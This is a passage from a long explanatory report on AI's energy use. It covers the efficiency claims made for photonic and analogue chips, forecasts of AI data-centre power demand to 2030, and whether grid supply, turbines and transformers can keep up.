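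Data centres already use optical cables between servers, but the signal first travels along electrical wires from the chip to a plug-in module. Lightmatter plans to shorten that path by moving the optics next to the processor in 2026 and into the same package in 2027. It expects a full system with optical computing only after 2030. In its post about the photonic processor, the company says connecting millions of chips is the problem to solve today.

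Lightmatter's Passage link carries up to 114 trillion bits per second, so at full speed, each picojoule saved per bit would reduce the power draw by 114 watts. But neither that speed nor the company's roadmap shows how many picojoules per bit the link saves compared with an electrical one.

Published estimates of the benefit for AI are also hard to interpret. In slides from 2024, the optical-link maker Ayar Labs projected a roughly 20-fold gain for AI agents running on a 14-trillion-parameter model. The figure comes from the company's own modeling and is for performance divided by both cost and power, so it could reflect cheaper hardware as much as lower energy use.

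Switches and the links outside the GPUs use less than a third of an AI data centre's power, so the direct saving must be far below 20-fold. Most of the potential gain is indirect, because GPUs would spend less time waiting for data if the links were faster. If the chips in a training run like Meta's could run at 60% of their rated speed instead of 40%, at the same power, the run would use a third less energy.

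## Would a far more efficient chip make a data centre far more efficient?

If every GPU in a data centre used a thousandth of its current energy and nothing else changed, the site would become only about 1.7 times as efficient. GPUs use about 40% of the power, and the other 60% would remain. A tenfold gain is possible only if the new design also replaces most of the equipment around the chips.

### The arithmetic of a partial saving

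Suppose a new chip cuts a share f of the site's energy by a factor g. The site then uses (1 − f) + f/g of what it used before, so its efficiency improves by:

gain = 1 ÷ ((1 − f) + f/g)

When f is 0.4, a chip 10 times as efficient gives a gain of 1.56, and one 1,000 times as efficient gives 1.67. Most of the benefit comes from the first factor of ten. If a chip saved energy only on arithmetic, which uses about 9% of the site's power, the gain could never exceed 1.1.

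This is too pessimistic, because chips that give off less heat also need less cooling and power conversion. In Epoch AI's breakdown, every 1,000 watts of GPUs come with 740 watts of other computing equipment and about 700 watts for the building. If the GPUs drew 1 watt instead, the building would need only about 300 watts, and the total would fall from 2,440 watts to 1,040, a 2.3-fold gain in efficiency.

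A redesigned system could also do without most of the ordinary processors, links and storage in each server. If it removed all of them, only the switches, the management machines and their cooling would remain, and the gain would be about 8-fold, which corresponds to an f of 0.88. With an f of 0.9, a system 1,000 times more efficient would give a 9.9-fold gain.

To make the whole site 1,000 times as efficient, engineers would have to cut its power use by 99.9%, including nearly all the power used for networking. Naveen Rao of Unconventional AI seems to accept this, calling the company's 1,000-fold goal "a systems problem as much as a physics problem" in Globes' *Energy efficient chip co Unconventional AI buys Israel's NeuReality*.

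The formula also applies when a new chip takes over only part of the work. Q.ANT (2026) sells its photonic processor as a co-processor for specific tasks, alongside GPUs. If it took over the tasks that account for half of the GPUs' energy use and did them 30 times as efficiently, the GPUs and co-processors together would be 1.9 times as efficient as the GPUs alone.

### A test for efficiency claims

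A comparison between two chips is fair if it meets six conditions:

- Both systems do the same task equally well.
- Both use numbers of the same length, or the shorter numbers don't reduce quality.
- Both handle the same number of requests at once.
- The conventional chip is a current one.
- The measurement covers the whole machine, including memory, converters, lasers and the host computer.
- The operation count states whether it includes multiplications by zero that the chip skipped.

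Comparing a new chip with an old one can by itself make the energy saving look ten times as large. TechTarget's *Is neuromorphic computing the future of AI hardware?* describes 2025 research in which a neuromorphic processor classified images with 99.5% less energy than Nvidia's GTX 1080, a GPU from 2016. That is a 200-fold saving, but if GPU efficiency improved by 30 to 40% a year after 2016, the saving over a 2025 model would be roughly 10- to 20-fold. Q.ANT's *Higher Performance, Less Energy* (2026) reports a sixfold energy saving, but only over the company's own first generation.

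The test is just as useful for digital chips. The Dutch startup EUCLYD reports that its first chip uses 4.1 picojoules per multiply-accumulate (IO+, *EUCLYD takes aim at Nvidia with 100x more efficient AI chip*, 2026), while Nvidia's B200 is rated at about 0.9 picojoules for 16-bit numbers. EUCLYD's planned rack would perform about 10¹⁸ low-precision operations per second on 125 kilowatts, or 8 TOPS/W, close to the B200's 9 TOPS/W at 4 bits. The rack figure covers more equipment than the B200 figure, but the 100-fold saving per token, which EUCLYD has only estimated, would still have to come mainly from keeping the chips busier or moving less data.

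| Claim | Conditions it meets | Conditions it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Loihi 2 language model: about half the energy per token | One request at a time on both systems, measured on the chips | Lower accuracy, some layers left out, baseline is a small robotics board |
| Hala Point: 15 TOPS/W | Sparsity stated | Random noise instead of a task, skipped operations counted |
| NorthPole: 72.7-fold saving | Same kind of task, card power measured | 28 users compared with one |
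| Unconventional AI: 1,000-fold saving | None yet | A goal, with no published energy measurement |
| Sun and colleagues: 5.9 microjoules per image | Same image set and quality score as the GPU models | Core simulated, decoder energy estimated from other chips |
| Lightmatter: 0.82 TOPS/W | Runs existing models, counts optical power | Host computer excluded, no energy figure per task |
| Q.ANT: 30-fold saving | None published | Baseline unnamed, whole system not covered |
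| Lumai: up to 90% less energy | Names the language models | No power, speed or baseline |

Q.ANT's wording has become more cautious. In June, Q.ANT (2026) described the 30-fold figure as a target for matrix operations "at the photonic circuit level", which excludes the rest of the processor and the server.

None of these claims meets all six conditions. IBM's later measurement of whole NorthPole servers comes closer to meeting them, and it showed no energy saving over GPUs that serve many users at once.

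### From small networks to frontier models

The leading models have around a trillion parameters, and most of the new chips can hold only a tiny fraction of that. Wright, Wang and colleagues report in *Physical Foundation Models* (2026) that the largest programmable analogue arrays store about a million parameters, and that chips made of several arrays store fewer than 100 million. One copy of DeepSeek V4-Pro, with 1.6 trillion parameters, would need at least 16,000 such chips, or about 100,000 Loihi 2 chips at the density of the Loihi 2 language model. A smaller machine could load the parameters in batches, but this would spend energy on the data movement the chips are meant to avoid, and the repeated writes would wear out some analogue memories.

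Fixing the parameters permanently when the chip is made saves a lot of space. The Canadian startup Taalas did this with HC1, a digital chip that holds all 8 billion parameters of Llama 3.1 8B. At that density, V4-Pro would fit on about 200 chips. Wright and colleagues put HC1's power use at about a tenth of that of a GPU running the same model. But a new model needs a new chip, which takes about two months to make, according to *AMD купила разработчика ИИ-чипов Taalas* (2026).

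Wright and colleagues go further and propose building the whole network into a physical object, such as a block of glass whose fine structure bends light in the right way. They suggest that such devices might hold 10¹⁵ parameters or more. This estimate rests on rough calculations that ignore, among other things, how heating would affect the glass.

Noise is a problem for any analogue design because analogue circuits pass small errors on to the next layer, whereas digital circuits restore every bit to a clean 0 or 1. Li, Wu and Chen (2026), in *Robust Parameter-Efficient LLM Adaptation on Analog Hardware*, attribute the noise to imprecise converters, noisy inputs and memory cells that can hold only a limited number of values. Some cells also drift. According to *Heterogeneous Mapping for Analog In-Memory Computing Accelerators* (2026), drift in phase-change memory, which stores a parameter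 as an electrical resistance, can make a carefully planned layout unsuitable within hours.

The effect of noise depends on the model. *Selective KV Cache Protection for Noise-Resilient LLM Inference on Analog Compute-In-Memory Systems* (2026) found that language models are especially sensitive to errors in the first and most recent tokens of a text. *Beyond Autoregression* (Feng, Ye and colleagues, 2026) compared ordinary language models with diffusion language models, which fill in a masked text over several rounds. In tests with a cluster of 16 analogue chips, the diffusion models tolerated 1.4 to 3 times as much noise in their parameters, apparently because they finalise each word later. Image generation may tolerate even more noise. In simulations by Sun and colleagues, random errors of 5% in 4-bit couplings worsened the FID by less than 0.5.

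Nobody knows how well these results apply to frontier models. The earlier studies listed in *Robust Heterogeneous Analog-Digital Computing for Mixture-of-Experts Models with Theoretical Generalization Guarantees* (2026) used analogue language models with only 1 to 3 billion parameters, and Li and colleagues have since reached 8 billion.

Long texts may be an even harder problem for in-memory chips, because attention has no fixed numbers that a chip can store once and reuse. By the formula in the section on running models, when Llama 3.1 8B generates a token after 68,000 tokens of text on a busy H100, about 99% of the GPU's energy goes to attention to those earlier tokens. A chip that used no energy on the fixed parameters would hardly reduce the total. The share is smaller for larger models and shorter texts, but coding agents routinely work with inputs this long.

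Splitting a model over thousands of chips also means sending every layer's results from one chip to the next, and analogue chips usually have to convert them to digital form first. Projections from a single chip can miss such overheads, as the projection for the Loihi 2 language model did.

Software is less mature too. TechTarget reports that each neuromorphic platform has its own programming tools, none as accessible as PyTorch, a standard program for building AI models. Photonic companies have made some progress. Q.ANT says the software company Daisytuner compiled an object-detection model directly from PyTorch for Q.ANT's processor. A large model on mixed hardware must also be divided well between analogue and digital units, and *Heterogeneous Mapping* counts about 10²⁴ possible divisions for a model with 70 billion parameters.

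Manufacturers would then have to make the chips in large numbers. Q.ANT still uses a pilot line in Stuttgart. Wright and colleagues warn that one short circuit or optical flaw could ruin a device with more than a billion built-in parameters. Makers of conventional memory solve this by including spare cells and switching them in after testing, but a network built into a block of glass may have no spare parts.

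### Why most of these chips only run finished models

Inference sends data through a network in one direction. Training also sends the error backwards through the same parameters to work out how each one should change, then makes those changes, which are usually very small. The hardware therefore has to run in reverse, store intermediate results and rewrite its parameters many times. An analogue cell with only a few dozen possible values cannot record such small changes. Li and colleagues work around this by adding up the changes digitally until they are large enough to write to the cell.

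Most physical networks therefore learn on digital computers (Guo, Braun and colleagues, 2026, *Local learning for stable backpropagation-free neural network training towards physical learning*). This also limits the savings. In a fleet like OpenAI's, where research and training take about half of the computing, chips that handled only the other half could at most double the overall efficiency. The limit is probably somewhat higher, because some research computing is inference, such as generating attempts for reinforcement learning.

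### Training a physical network

*Training of Physical Neural Networks* (Momeni, Rahmani and colleagues, 2024), a review published in *Nature* in 2025, compares the main ways to train physical hardware. In the simplest, engineers build a digital model of the device, train the model and copy its parameters to the device. This usually takes more computing than training an ordinary network, because the computer also has to simulate the physics. Small differences between the model and the device can also grow from layer to layer, according to *In situ fine-tuning of in silico trained Optical Neural Networks* (2025).

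Physics-aware training reduces that problem by running the forward pass on the real device and using the digital model only to estimate how the parameters should change. These estimates only have to be roughly in the right direction. But the forward pass is only about a third of the arithmetic in ordinary training, so even if the device used no energy, training would be at most 1.5 times as energy-efficient.

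Direct feedback alignment trains a network without running it backwards. It multiplies the output error by fixed random numbers, which optical hardware can do easily, and sends the result straight to every layer. Wang, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Streamlined optical training of large-scale modern deep learning architectures*, used it to train a language model on film dialogue. Light did the random multiplication, while the model itself was digital. The method tends to lose accuracy, especially in networks for images and sequences. Another approach, local learning, gives each layer its own target, but it is unclear whether this works beyond small laboratory demonstrations.

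Engineers can also train a device by trial and error, changing its settings and keeping the changes that help. This needs no model of the device, but it takes longer as the number of parameters grows. *Model-free front-to-end training of a large high performance laser neural network* (2025) describes a laser network that learned entirely on its own hardware and outperformed a simple linear classifier. *In Situ Training of Optical Neural Networks by Coding Agents* (2026) describes an AI agent that tuned a network by replacing its raw settings with familiar optical elements and adjusting those using measurements alone. More capable AI models got better results, so this method may improve quickly.

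Equilibrium propagation suits oscillators and Ising machines because it uses the way they settle. The network first settles freely. A small force then pushes its output towards the right answer, and it settles again. For the oscillators described earlier, each coupling changes in proportion to:

cos(θⱼ − θᵢ) after the push − cos(θⱼ − θᵢ) before it

If the push brings two phases closer, their coupling becomes more positive. Updating each coupling requires information only from the two oscillators it connects. A version of this method on a quantum annealer recognised handwritten digits as accurately as software did, but it needed external memory to store the two states. Momeni and colleagues suggest that training methods based on physical dynamics could eventually use one ten-thousandth of the energy that GPUs use.

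These networks are still tiny. The review's example of a complex network trained with the physics-aware method has 10,000 parameters. A frontier model has about 100 million times as many. No method has matched ordinary training at large scale.

### How long deployment could take

Even a digital chip takes years to reach volume production. EUCLYD was founded in 2024, had its first working chip in 2026 and plans full production in 2028. It had the advantage of an established manufacturer, Samsung.

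Photonic computing has moved more slowly. Q.ANT was founded in 2018 and made its first deployment in a working supercomputing centre in 2025 (Q.ANT, 2026). It announced its first commercial customer, the cloud provider IONOS, in May 2026. ServerNews' *Фотонные сопроцессоры Q.ANT NPU Gen 2+ ускорят работу ИИ* reports that commercial systems with Q.ANT's newest processors are due in the second half of 2027. Lightmatter expects full systems with optical computing only after 2030.

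Unconventional AI described a five-year schedule to Reuters, which would end in late 2030 if counted from the company's fundraising in December 2025. Its research is running ahead of plan, but a test chip is still a long way from a product that a data centre can buy by the thousand.

GPUs will keep improving. If their efficiency rises by 30 to 40% a year, it will be about three to four times today's level by 2030. A chip ten times as efficient as today's GPUs would then be about three times as efficient as new ones.

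Momeni and colleagues argue that physical networks will have to be thousands or even millions of times as efficient as digital chips to succeed commercially, because the industry has invested so much in digital hardware. That threshold seems too high. In November 2026, AMD bought Taalas for up to $2.9 billion, though Taalas's HC1 chip cuts power use only about tenfold. But HC1 is digital and runs an existing model, so buyers may well demand a larger saving from hardware that requires new software, training methods and factories.

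## How much power would continued scaling need?

AI data centres had about 30 gigawatts (GW) of power capacity at the end of 2025. If AI computing keeps growing at its recent pace, they will need roughly 570 GW by the end of 2030. Published forecasts are far lower, mainly because forecasters expect shipments of AI chips to grow more slowly.

### What AI can draw today

Epoch AI calculated the 30 GW figure by multiplying the number of AI chips sold by their rated power, then by 2.5 to cover the rest of the data centre. The estimate assumes every chip runs at full load at the same time. It also includes chips that buyers have received but may not have switched on yet, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*.

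The total is probably close to 50 GW by now. In late November 2026, Epoch AI tracked 99 AI data centres with a combined 15.7 GW of IT power, or 20.4 GW including cooling and other overhead. In September, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* covered 86 sites with an estimated 44% of the world's AI computing. If the 99 sites hold about the same share, the world total is around 46 GW. Growth of 1.8 times a year, the rate derived below, would give 51 GW.

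The largest single sites have just passed 1 GW. On 6 November, Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* ranked Amazon's New Carlisle site, which serves Anthropic, first with about 1,037 MW of IT power, followed by Colossus 2, Elon Musk's newer site in Memphis (946 MW), and OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene (824 MW). By the end of the month, Epoch AI had raised its figure for Colossus 2 to 1,246 MW, moving it into first place. The order is uncertain because about one in five of these estimates is off by more than a factor of 1.4.

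The site with the most power doesn't always have the most computing capacity. Abilene has about 25% more capacity than New Carlisle with a fifth less power, presumably because New Carlisle uses Amazon's own chips, which complete fewer operations per watt.

### Capacity and actual draw

A data centre's capacity is the most power it can draw. Epoch AI estimates that AI data centres draw 60 to 80% of their capacity on average, because of idle time and maintenance. Annual electricity use, given below in terawatt-hours (TWh, trillions of watt-hours), depends on this average draw.

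AI-focused data centres used 155 TWh in 2025, an average of 17.7 GW, according to International Energy Agency (IEA) data in Our World in Data's *How much energy do data centers and artificial intelligence use?* (2026). If their capacity grew 1.8-fold during the year to reach 30 GW, it averaged about 23 GW, and they drew 78% of that. Epoch AI's and the IEA's figures are therefore consistent, which is reassuring because they used different data on chips and servers.

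On those numbers, AI used about 0.5% of the world's electricity in 2025 and probably about 2% of America's. All data centres together used 1.5% of the world's and 5% of America's. But they accounted for about 50% of the increase in American demand that year, according to *Half of all new electricity demand…* (Bove 2026).

The Energy Institute, an industry body, estimates that all data centres used 788 TWh in 2025, much more than the IEA's estimate of 485 TWh. Our World in Data attributes up to two-thirds of the gap to cryptocurrency mining, which the IEA excludes. Much of the rest probably arises because the Energy Institute estimates consumption from installed capacity and an assumed rate of use. For the United States, the Energy Institute's figure is nearly 313 TWh, according to McCarthy, and the IEA's is 224 TWh.

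### How fast power demand is growing

The computing capacity that chipmakers add each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly 6-fold in 2023, according to Epoch AI. Dividing that by the 1.4-fold yearly gain in leading chips' efficiency gives:

growth in power = 2.5 ÷ 1.4 ≈ 1.8 times a year

At that rate, power doubles every 14 months. The 2.5-fold growth figure is for newly added chips, but the total stock grows at nearly the same rate. Li's figure for all chips sold to date is 2.6-fold. The 1.4-fold efficiency gain is less certain. Epoch AI found that the efficiency of a broader set of GPUs improved by only 26% a year, which would make power grow 2.0-fold a year. Both estimates are consistent with the yearly doubling that Ostrovsky reports.

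Better hardware would greatly reduce the power needed. If efficiency doubled every year and computing still grew 2.5-fold a year, power would grow only 1.25-fold a year, to about 90 GW by the end of 2030. A one-off tenfold efficiency gain across all AI chips would delay any given level of power demand by about four years, provided it did not lead companies to buy more computing.

The largest sites are growing faster than the total. According to Epoch AI, the record for power at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, or 2.3-fold a year, and the record for computing at one site has doubled every seven months, or 3.3-fold a year. Dividing 3.3 by 2.3 gives a 1.4-fold yearly gain in efficiency, the same as before.

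That pace may not last. The largest planned site in Epoch AI's ranking, Microsoft's Fairwater Wisconsin, should reach 2.3 GW of IT power in the second quarter of 2028. If the record kept doubling every ten months, it would exceed 4 GW by then. Developers could still close the gap, because the ranking omits planned sites where construction hasn't started, and the largest sites have gone from empty land to operation in under two years.

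If total capacity keeps growing 1.8-fold a year, it will reach 315 GW at the end of 2029 and 570 GW a year later. At 70% average draw, AI would use about 2,600 TWh in 2030, or 8% of the world's electricity generation in 2025. The IEA's *Key Questions on Energy and AI* (2026) gives a cost of $40,000 to $50,000 per kilowatt for advanced AI data centres, so building the extra capacity would cost more than $20 trillion. The IEA's forecast implies $3.9 trillion of investment in all data centres from 2026 to 2030. Growth will therefore probably slow before 2030 even if electricity is plentiful.

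### Forecasts to 2030

For single training runs, Epoch AI and EPRI forecast in August 2025 that the largest would draw 4 to 16 GW by 2030. They expected training computing to keep growing 4- to 5-fold a year, while chips became more efficient and runs became 10 to 20% longer each year. With middle values:

growth in power = 4.5 ÷ (1.4 × 1.15) ≈ 2.8 times a year

The forecast has power growing by a factor of 2.2 to 2.9 a year, where 2.2 is the historical rate. A run that drew 130 MW in mid-2025, about what Grok 4's would have drawn over 100 days, would grow to 4.5 GW by the start of 2030 at the lower rate and 16 GW at the higher. The forecast does not model whether anyone could supply that much power. It is hard to check so far because Grok 4's is still the largest run with a public estimate.

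According to the same study, more than 100 GW of AI capacity worldwide was plausible by 2030, with more than 50 GW of it in the United States. By July 2026, Ostrovsky was projecting that American AI data centres would reach 100 GW by the end of the decade if the trend continued. Much of the difference between the two US figures probably comes from a higher starting point. The 2025 study started from an assumed 5 GW of US AI capacity at the time, but if the United States had half of the world's 30 GW at the end of that year, it had 15 GW.

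If those 15 GW grew by a factor of 1.8 each year, they would reach 157 GW by the end of 2029. Ostrovsky's 100 GW matches this if it is average draw, which seems likely because he compares it with American industry's average consumption of 120 GW. An average draw of 100 GW would come to 876 TWh over a year.

The IEA expects much slower growth. In its base case, all data centres use 945 TWh in 2030, about 3% of the world's electricity. AI-focused ones use 465 TWh, up from 155 TWh in 2025, which is growth of about 25% a year. Electricity use at AI-focused sites rose by 50% in 2025, according to the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*. If that rate continued, those sites would use nearly 1,200 TWh in 2030.

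The slowdown comes from the IEA's assumptions about hardware. Its model adds up the servers that manufacturers expect to ship, estimates how much power each one draws, and adds storage, networking and cooling. In the base case, yearly shipments of AI chips grow only 2.2-fold between 2025 and 2030. One reason is the supply of high-bandwidth memory, which analysts cited by the IEA estimate can support at most about 25 GW of new AI servers a year through 2027. Growth of 1.8 times a year would require more than 30 GW of new servers in 2027, so if the analysts are right, a memory shortage will slow AI's growth that year regardless of electricity supply.

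The IEA's other cases range from 833 to 1,008 TWh in 2030. That range seems too narrow, given how much forecasts for the United States alone differ. By 2035 it widens to between 942 and 1,637 TWh.

Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory also counts servers, and the IEA adopted its method. Yet the laboratory's *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026) forecasts that American data centres will use 649 TWh in 2030, while the IEA expects 426 TWh. Even the laboratory's lowest forecast, 521 TWh, exceeds the IEA's. The laboratory's estimate for 2024, 192 TWh, is close to the IEA's 183 TWh, so they disagree mostly about future growth. If the laboratory is right about the United States and the IEA is right about everywhere else, the world total in 2030 will be nearly 1,170 TWh, above the IEA's highest case.

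The laboratory's result depends heavily on how busy servers are. In the IEA's version of the calculation:

average power = idle power + utilisation × (maximum power − idle power)

Smith and colleagues' central national forecast of 649 TWh assumes that an AI server used for inference draws 20% of its rated power when idle and is 20% utilised in 2030, so its average draw is about 36% of its rated power. Raising both assumptions to 30% increases the average draw to 51% and the forecast to 782 TWh. In the central case, servers used for training are 80% utilised and draw about 84% of their rated power. Shipping 15% fewer AI chips to American sites would reduce the central forecast to 578 TWh, and replacing chips after four years instead of five would reduce it to 590 TWh.

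In an update to EPRI's *Powering Intelligence*, Blanford, Wilson and colleagues based their scenarios not on servers but on sites that are operating, under construction or planned, with different assumptions about how many projects developers will finish. They expect American data centres, including cryptocurrency mines, to use 380 to 790 TWh in 2030, or 9 to 17% of the country's electricity.

| Forecast for 2030 | What it covers | TWh | Basis |
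|---|---|---|---|
| Growth of 1.8 times a year | World, AI only | about 2,600 | Rough extrapolation from chip sales |
| IEA | World, AI-focused sites | 465 | Server shipments |
| IEA | World, all data centres | 945 (833–1,008) | Server shipments |
| Ostrovsky | United States, AI only | about 880, if 100 GW is average draw | Extrapolation of the recent trend |
| Smith and colleagues | United States, all data centres | 649 (521–843) | Server shipments |
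| Blanford and colleagues | United States, with cryptocurrency mining | 380–790 | Construction projects |
| IEA | United States, all data centres | 426 | Server shipments |

The US Energy Information Administration (EIA) has a much lower long-term forecast. It expects data-centre servers to use between 446 and 818 TWh in 2050. That excludes cooling and other equipment, but it would still mean that most of the growth others expect by 2030 takes decades.

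### Why announced projects overstate demand

Requests for grid connections are a poor guide to future demand. In Texas, large customers, mainly data centres, had asked for about 63 GW by December 2024 and over 230 GW by January 2026, according to the IEA. The state's record demand was 85 GW. An application costs far less than a data centre, so a developer can apply in several places and build in one. Developers also often request larger connections than they need at first, and data centres take time to fill with servers.

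Uptime Institute's *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026) tracked more than 350 proposed sites of over 100 megawatts each. The institute, which advises data-centre operators, expects developers to build half of these sites and half of those built to reach their planned power, and concludes that data centres will use 25% of the planned power.

That figure is probably a little low, because it leaves out sites that developers build but only partly fill. If those sites reached half of their planned power on average, the total would be about 37%. Even a quarter of the Texas requests would be 58 GW, two-thirds of the state's record demand. Developers keep proposing more, with 84 new sites of this size in the first half of 2026, according to Uptime Institute's *Giant data centers 1H26* (2026).

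Utilities' forecasts may include some of the same duplication. They expect data centres to add about 90 GW to American peak demand by 2030, while industry estimates are 60 to 65 GW, according to Energy Central's *U.S. Peak Load Growth to Soar Principally Due to Data Centers*. That is a large difference for a company deciding whether to build a power plant, but even the lower estimate would mean the fastest growth in decades.

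Duplicate applications are much less of a problem for forecasts based on chips, because a developer may propose the same data centre to several utilities but a manufacturer ships each chip only once. Chip forecasts can still be too high if buyers cancel orders, and they all depend on uncertain assumptions about how the chips will be used. Koomey and Masanet, in *Understanding AI Energy Use*, warn that many recent assessments of AI's effects lack rigour.

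### How earlier forecasts have done

The best-known overestimate is the upper end of a 2024 IEA projection that data centres and cryptocurrency mining could use 620 to 1,050 TWh by 2026. Brookings' *Global energy demands within the AI regulatory landscape* still quotes the 1,050 TWh figure. Gartner (2026), a research company, now expects data centres to use 565 TWh that year. Adding 150 to 200 TWh for mining gives 715 to 765 TWh, which is within the IEA's range but about 30% below its upper end.

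Some of EPRI's forecasts, by contrast, were too low. In 2024, its *Powering Intelligence* forecast that data centres would use between 4.6 and 9.1% of American electricity in 2030. They already used about 5% in 2025, so the two lowest of its four scenarios, 4.6 and 5.0%, had been reached five years early. EPRI's new forecasts are about 60% higher. Utilities have raised their forecast of five-year growth in total peak demand even more, from 38 GW to 166 GW, but nobody can yet say whether the new figure is more accurate.

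In December 2024, Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory forecast that data centres would use 6.7 to 12% of American electricity by 2028, and that forecast has held up well so far. The laboratory's estimate for 2024 turned out slightly high, partly because manufacturers shipped fewer GPUs than the earlier data indicated. Smith and colleagues now expect 464 TWh in 2028, in the middle of the original range. This is a weak test, because it mostly compares two of the laboratory's own forecasts.

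Data centres' electricity use grew by 17% in 2025, which was also in line with the IEA's more recent projections, published that April. However, S&P Global's *Surging US data center power demand tests sustainability targets* (2026) reports that American demand rose by 25% by its measure, faster than even some of the most bullish forecasts. One year's growth is a poor guide to 2030, because most of the servers that data centres will use then have not been built yet.

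## Can electricity supply keep up?

Electricity supply can probably keep up with AI, though many data centres will open late and more of them will have to generate their own power. The American grid has almost no spare capacity for its busiest hours, and new turbines and grid connections take years. But electricity is a small part of the cost of AI computing, so developers can afford expensive ways around the shortage. Money helps less with emissions permits, local opposition and household electricity bills.

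### The case that power is the limit

Naveen Rao of Unconventional AI expects power to become the fundamental limit on AI scaling within a few years and argues that incremental improvements won't be enough. "AI scaling is hard because of energy," he said, according to The Next Web. Rao has a commercial interest in this view because he hopes to sell a chip that addresses the problem, but people without that interest have reached similar conclusions.

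The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington, has argued in two papers that electricity supply constrains AI. One of them, *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance*, calls electricity the most binding constraint on American computing capacity. Developers care more about how soon a site can get power than about the price of that power, and in Northern Virginia, the world's largest data-centre market, they wait up to seven years for it. According to the paper, the largest cloud companies could not get enough electricity even for the chips they already had.

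American power plants' total capacity grew by 172 GW after 2010, to 1,318 GW. But their dependable capacity, the amount grid operators can rely on when demand peaks, has hardly grown since 2010 and may have shrunk, because coal plants have closed and most new plants are solar or wind. PJM, the largest American grid operator, which serves much of the mid-Atlantic and Midwest, counts 95% of a nuclear plant's capacity as dependable, compared with 84% for coal, 78% for gas, 34% for onshore wind and 13% for solar. At those rates, replacing 1 GW of coal takes about 6.5 GW of solar.

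CSIS's *The Rise of “Watt’s Law”* goes further and concludes that power, rather than silicon, now limits how fast companies can add AI computing. Its "law" is a rule of thumb that AI capability grows with available power multiplied by the whole system's efficiency. By that rule, a power shortage alone slows AI but does not cap it, because better efficiency can still raise capability.

The strongest evidence for this view is the backlog of equipment orders. Martucci's *GE Vernova gas turbine backlog climbs to 116 GW* (2026) reports that GE Vernova, one of the three big makers of gas turbines, had a backlog of 116 GW in July. According to MarketBeat's *GE Vernova Raises Gas Contract Outlook, Sees $250 Billion Backlog by 2027*, by December the company was selling delivery slots for 2030 to 2032 and expected to be effectively sold out through 2032 by the end of next year. It plans to produce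 30 GW a year by 2030, so the 150 GW it expects to have under contract by then would take five years to make. ServerNews' *Портфолио заказаов GE Vernova достигло $197 млрд* reports that data-centre operators make up only about a fifth of its gas customers.

Transformers are just as scarce. In *US Grid Constraints*, an analysis from the research firm SemiAnalysis, Eliahou Ontiveros, Orejas and colleagues (2026) report that power plants now wait three to four years for turbines and for the transformers that connect them to the grid, up from the usual 18 months or so. They expect the United States to add less than 10 GW of gas plants in each of 2026 and 2027, and only about 15 GW a year of dependable capacity from all sources, while developers add 21 GW of data centres in 2026 alone. They estimate that the grid's spare capacity will be gone by 2027.

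PJM is already short of capacity. In its auction for 2027–28, power plants committed to making enough capacity available for a reserve of 14.4% above expected peak demand, below PJM's target of 20%.

Some large projects have slipped as a result of problems like these:

- **Port Washington, Wisconsin.** Oracle's 1.3 GW campus needs a new high-voltage line. The company that will build the line applied to state regulators in September 2025, then filed 564 more documents that changed the routes and costs. The regulators closed the case on 10 September 2026 without a decision, and the company applied again eight days later. Full power may not arrive until April 2029, according to TechRadar's *Why Oracle’s 1.3GW Project Lighthouse may not see full power until 2029*, although two of the four buildings already have walls and roofs.
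- **Loughton, England.** Nscale planned to open a 90-megawatt site in 2027. The local network operator has told the company that the grid can't supply it until the early 2030s, TechRadar's *Nvidia-backed Neocloud Nscale faces years of delay* reports.
- **Project Jupiter, New Mexico.** State regulators blocked a gas pipeline for another large Oracle site. Oracle then issued a force majeure notice, which protects it financially if events outside its control delay or end the project, according to The Week's *Data centers*, published in October.

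Texas used to welcome data centres but is now holding them back. In June, large customers there were waiting to connect 474 GW, up from 63 GW at the end of 2024 and more than five times the state's record demand. Texas then froze new permits, as McEntush (2026) describes in *Why Texas Is Making Data Centers Wait*, an article for the venture-capital firm Andreessen Horowitz.

### The case that buyers can pay their way out

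Epoch AI's researchers accept that these shortages exist but doubt they will hold AI back much. Ostrovsky argues that energy costs little compared with hardware, so a company that can pay for the chips can probably pay for the power.

A rough calculation supports this. Suppose a 1 GW site costs $30 billion, its owner writes that off over five years, and electricity costs $70 per megawatt-hour:

1,000 megawatts × 8,760 hours × $70 ≈ $610 million a year for electricity

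$30 billion ÷ 5 years = $6 billion a year for the site

Electricity makes up about 9% of the total of $6.6 billion, so doubling its price would add about a tenth.

The result doesn't depend much on the assumed cost of the site. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* estimates about $24 billion per gigawatt for buildings and chips, and the International Energy Agency gives $40 billion to $50 billion for advanced sites. Across that range, doubling the price of electricity adds 6 to 11% to the total cost. Even at $200 per megawatt-hour, electricity would be less than a quarter of the total.

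Delay is much more expensive. A finished site that stands idle loses $500 million of its value every month, about as much as ten months of electricity. A developer could therefore pay double for power for most of a year to open one month sooner, and still break even. (A developer who sees the delay coming can send the chips elsewhere and lose less.)

Lost revenue may matter even more. *How AI Labs Are Solving the Power Crisis* (Pandey, Eliahou Ontiveros and Patel, December 2025) estimated that a gigawatt of AI computing could earn a cloud provider $10 billion to $12 billion a year. SemiAnalysis has since suggested that selling a leading model's answers can bring in $100 billion per gigawatt a year. That can't be typical, because the world's roughly 50 GW of AI data centres would then earn $5 trillion a year.

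Developers' willingness to pay more helps only if manufacturers can supply more generating equipment. Otherwise, developers just bid up the price of the same turbines. This has partly happened, and GE Vernova expects its average price per kilowatt to be almost 50% higher this year than in 2025. But high prices have also drawn in manufacturers that used to sell engines for ships and factories. SemiAnalysis now counts 22 companies with large orders for off-grid power at data centres, up from 12 a year ago.

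### Delivering power is harder than generating it

America's power plants can generate far more electricity over a year than customers use. Works in Progress' *Why American data centers can’t plug in* (2026) reports that 42% of the capacity of Texas's main grid went unused for half of 2024. Grids are built to meet a few hours of extreme demand, usually on very hot or cold days, and much of the equipment is idle for the rest of the year.

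SemiAnalysis finds that the grid is running out of capacity, while Works in Progress finds no shortage of energy. These findings are compatible because SemiAnalysis counts the capacity available in the busiest hours, when a new data centre could cause a blackout. In almost every other hour of the year, the same grid could easily supply the data centre, provided the power lines could carry the electricity there.

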